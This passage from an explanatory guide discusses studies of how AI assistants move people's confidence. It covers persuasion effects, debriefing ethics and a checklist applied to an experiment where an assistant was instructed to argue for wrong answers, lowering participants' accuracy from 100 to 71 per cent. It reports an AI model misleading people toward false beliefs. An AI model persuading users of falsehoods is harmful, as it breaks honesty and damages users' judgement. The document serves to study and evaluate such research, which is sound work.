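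The lasting 8 points may not be persuasion either, because some people may have accepted a fact about cars on trust or stuck to their earlier answer. A question about a car that nobody discussed would help show whether they understood the reasons.

Subtracting the bare pull from the pull with reasons isolates the effect of the reasons only if a position has the same influence with reasons as without. It may not, because people may take a position more seriously when it comes with a good argument. So although the difference is 6 points at first and 7 after a week, the effect of the reasons may still have faded.

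### What the researchers owe participants

The researchers misled participants by letting them think the assistant was giving its best judgement, and it supported the wrong part for about half of the participants who talked to it. An ethics committee should approve this deception in advance, along with the week's delay before participants learn the truth. The consent form should warn people that the study withholds some information and that the assistant may be wrong.

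*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes a good debriefing. The consent form mentioned deception and promised a full explanation. At the end, the researchers explained the study's purpose and told participants that the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for particular answers, some of them incorrect. They also gave each participant a list of every question they had answered, with the correct answers, and an email address for concerns.

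In the invented study, the debriefing has to do more than tell people about the coin toss, because the pull was still 8 points afterwards. The researchers should also tell each person what the mechanic found, which of the assistant's reasons were misleading, and what it left out. They should then ask again how sure people are, to check that the explanation worked. People who don't return after a week must get the same explanation by email, since they may otherwise keep believing something false about brakes.

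### A checklist for someone else's study

The questions below apply to most studies of AI assistants and confidence. The right-hand column gives the answers for the experiment that compared conversations with one-line hints. Its 420 participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then received advice on five of them. On the last of the five, confidence moved an average of 39 points towards the assistant's answer after a conversation and 20 points after a hint.

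| Question | Conversations compared with hints |
|---|---|
| Which confidence did the researchers measure? | Confidence in the starting answer, and whether people switched |
| What did people without an assistant do? | Every group received advice from an assistant |
| Who decided when the assistant agreed? | The researchers, who made it oppose everyone on the last question |
| What else differed between the groups? | People in conversations also wrote messages and could spend up to five minutes on them |
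| Did the assistant do what the researchers intended? | Mostly, but it sometimes conceded when arguing for a false answer |
| Could ratings have changed anyway? | Yes, because the last question was the one each person was most confidently right about (95 per cent sure on average), so confidence would tend to fall |
| How small an effect could the study detect? (Multiply the standard error by 2.8.) | About 9.5 points for conversation compared with hint |
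| Did the researchers name their main measure in advance? | Yes, it was switching answers |
| If they claim that one effect is larger than another, did they test the difference? | Yes, and the two measures gave different results |
| How many people are missing from the analysis? | 65 of 486, leaving between 39 and 61 in each of eight groups |
| Was the change in confidence justified? | No, the assistant was always wrong on the last question, and accuracy fell from 100 to 71 per cent |
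| Did the change last? | Unknown, because people gave their last rating straight after the advice |

Because the study had no no-assistant group, we can't tell how much of the 39 or the 20 points would have occurred anyway. The 19-point gap between them is more reliable, because without advice, confidence would have tended to fall by about the same amount in both groups. The gap is good evidence that a conversation with an opposing assistant moves people further than a bare answer does. The assistant's arguments are the most likely cause, but the extra time and writing may have contributed. Since the assistant never agreed with anyone on the last question, this comparison can't show how much its agreement would have raised their confidence.
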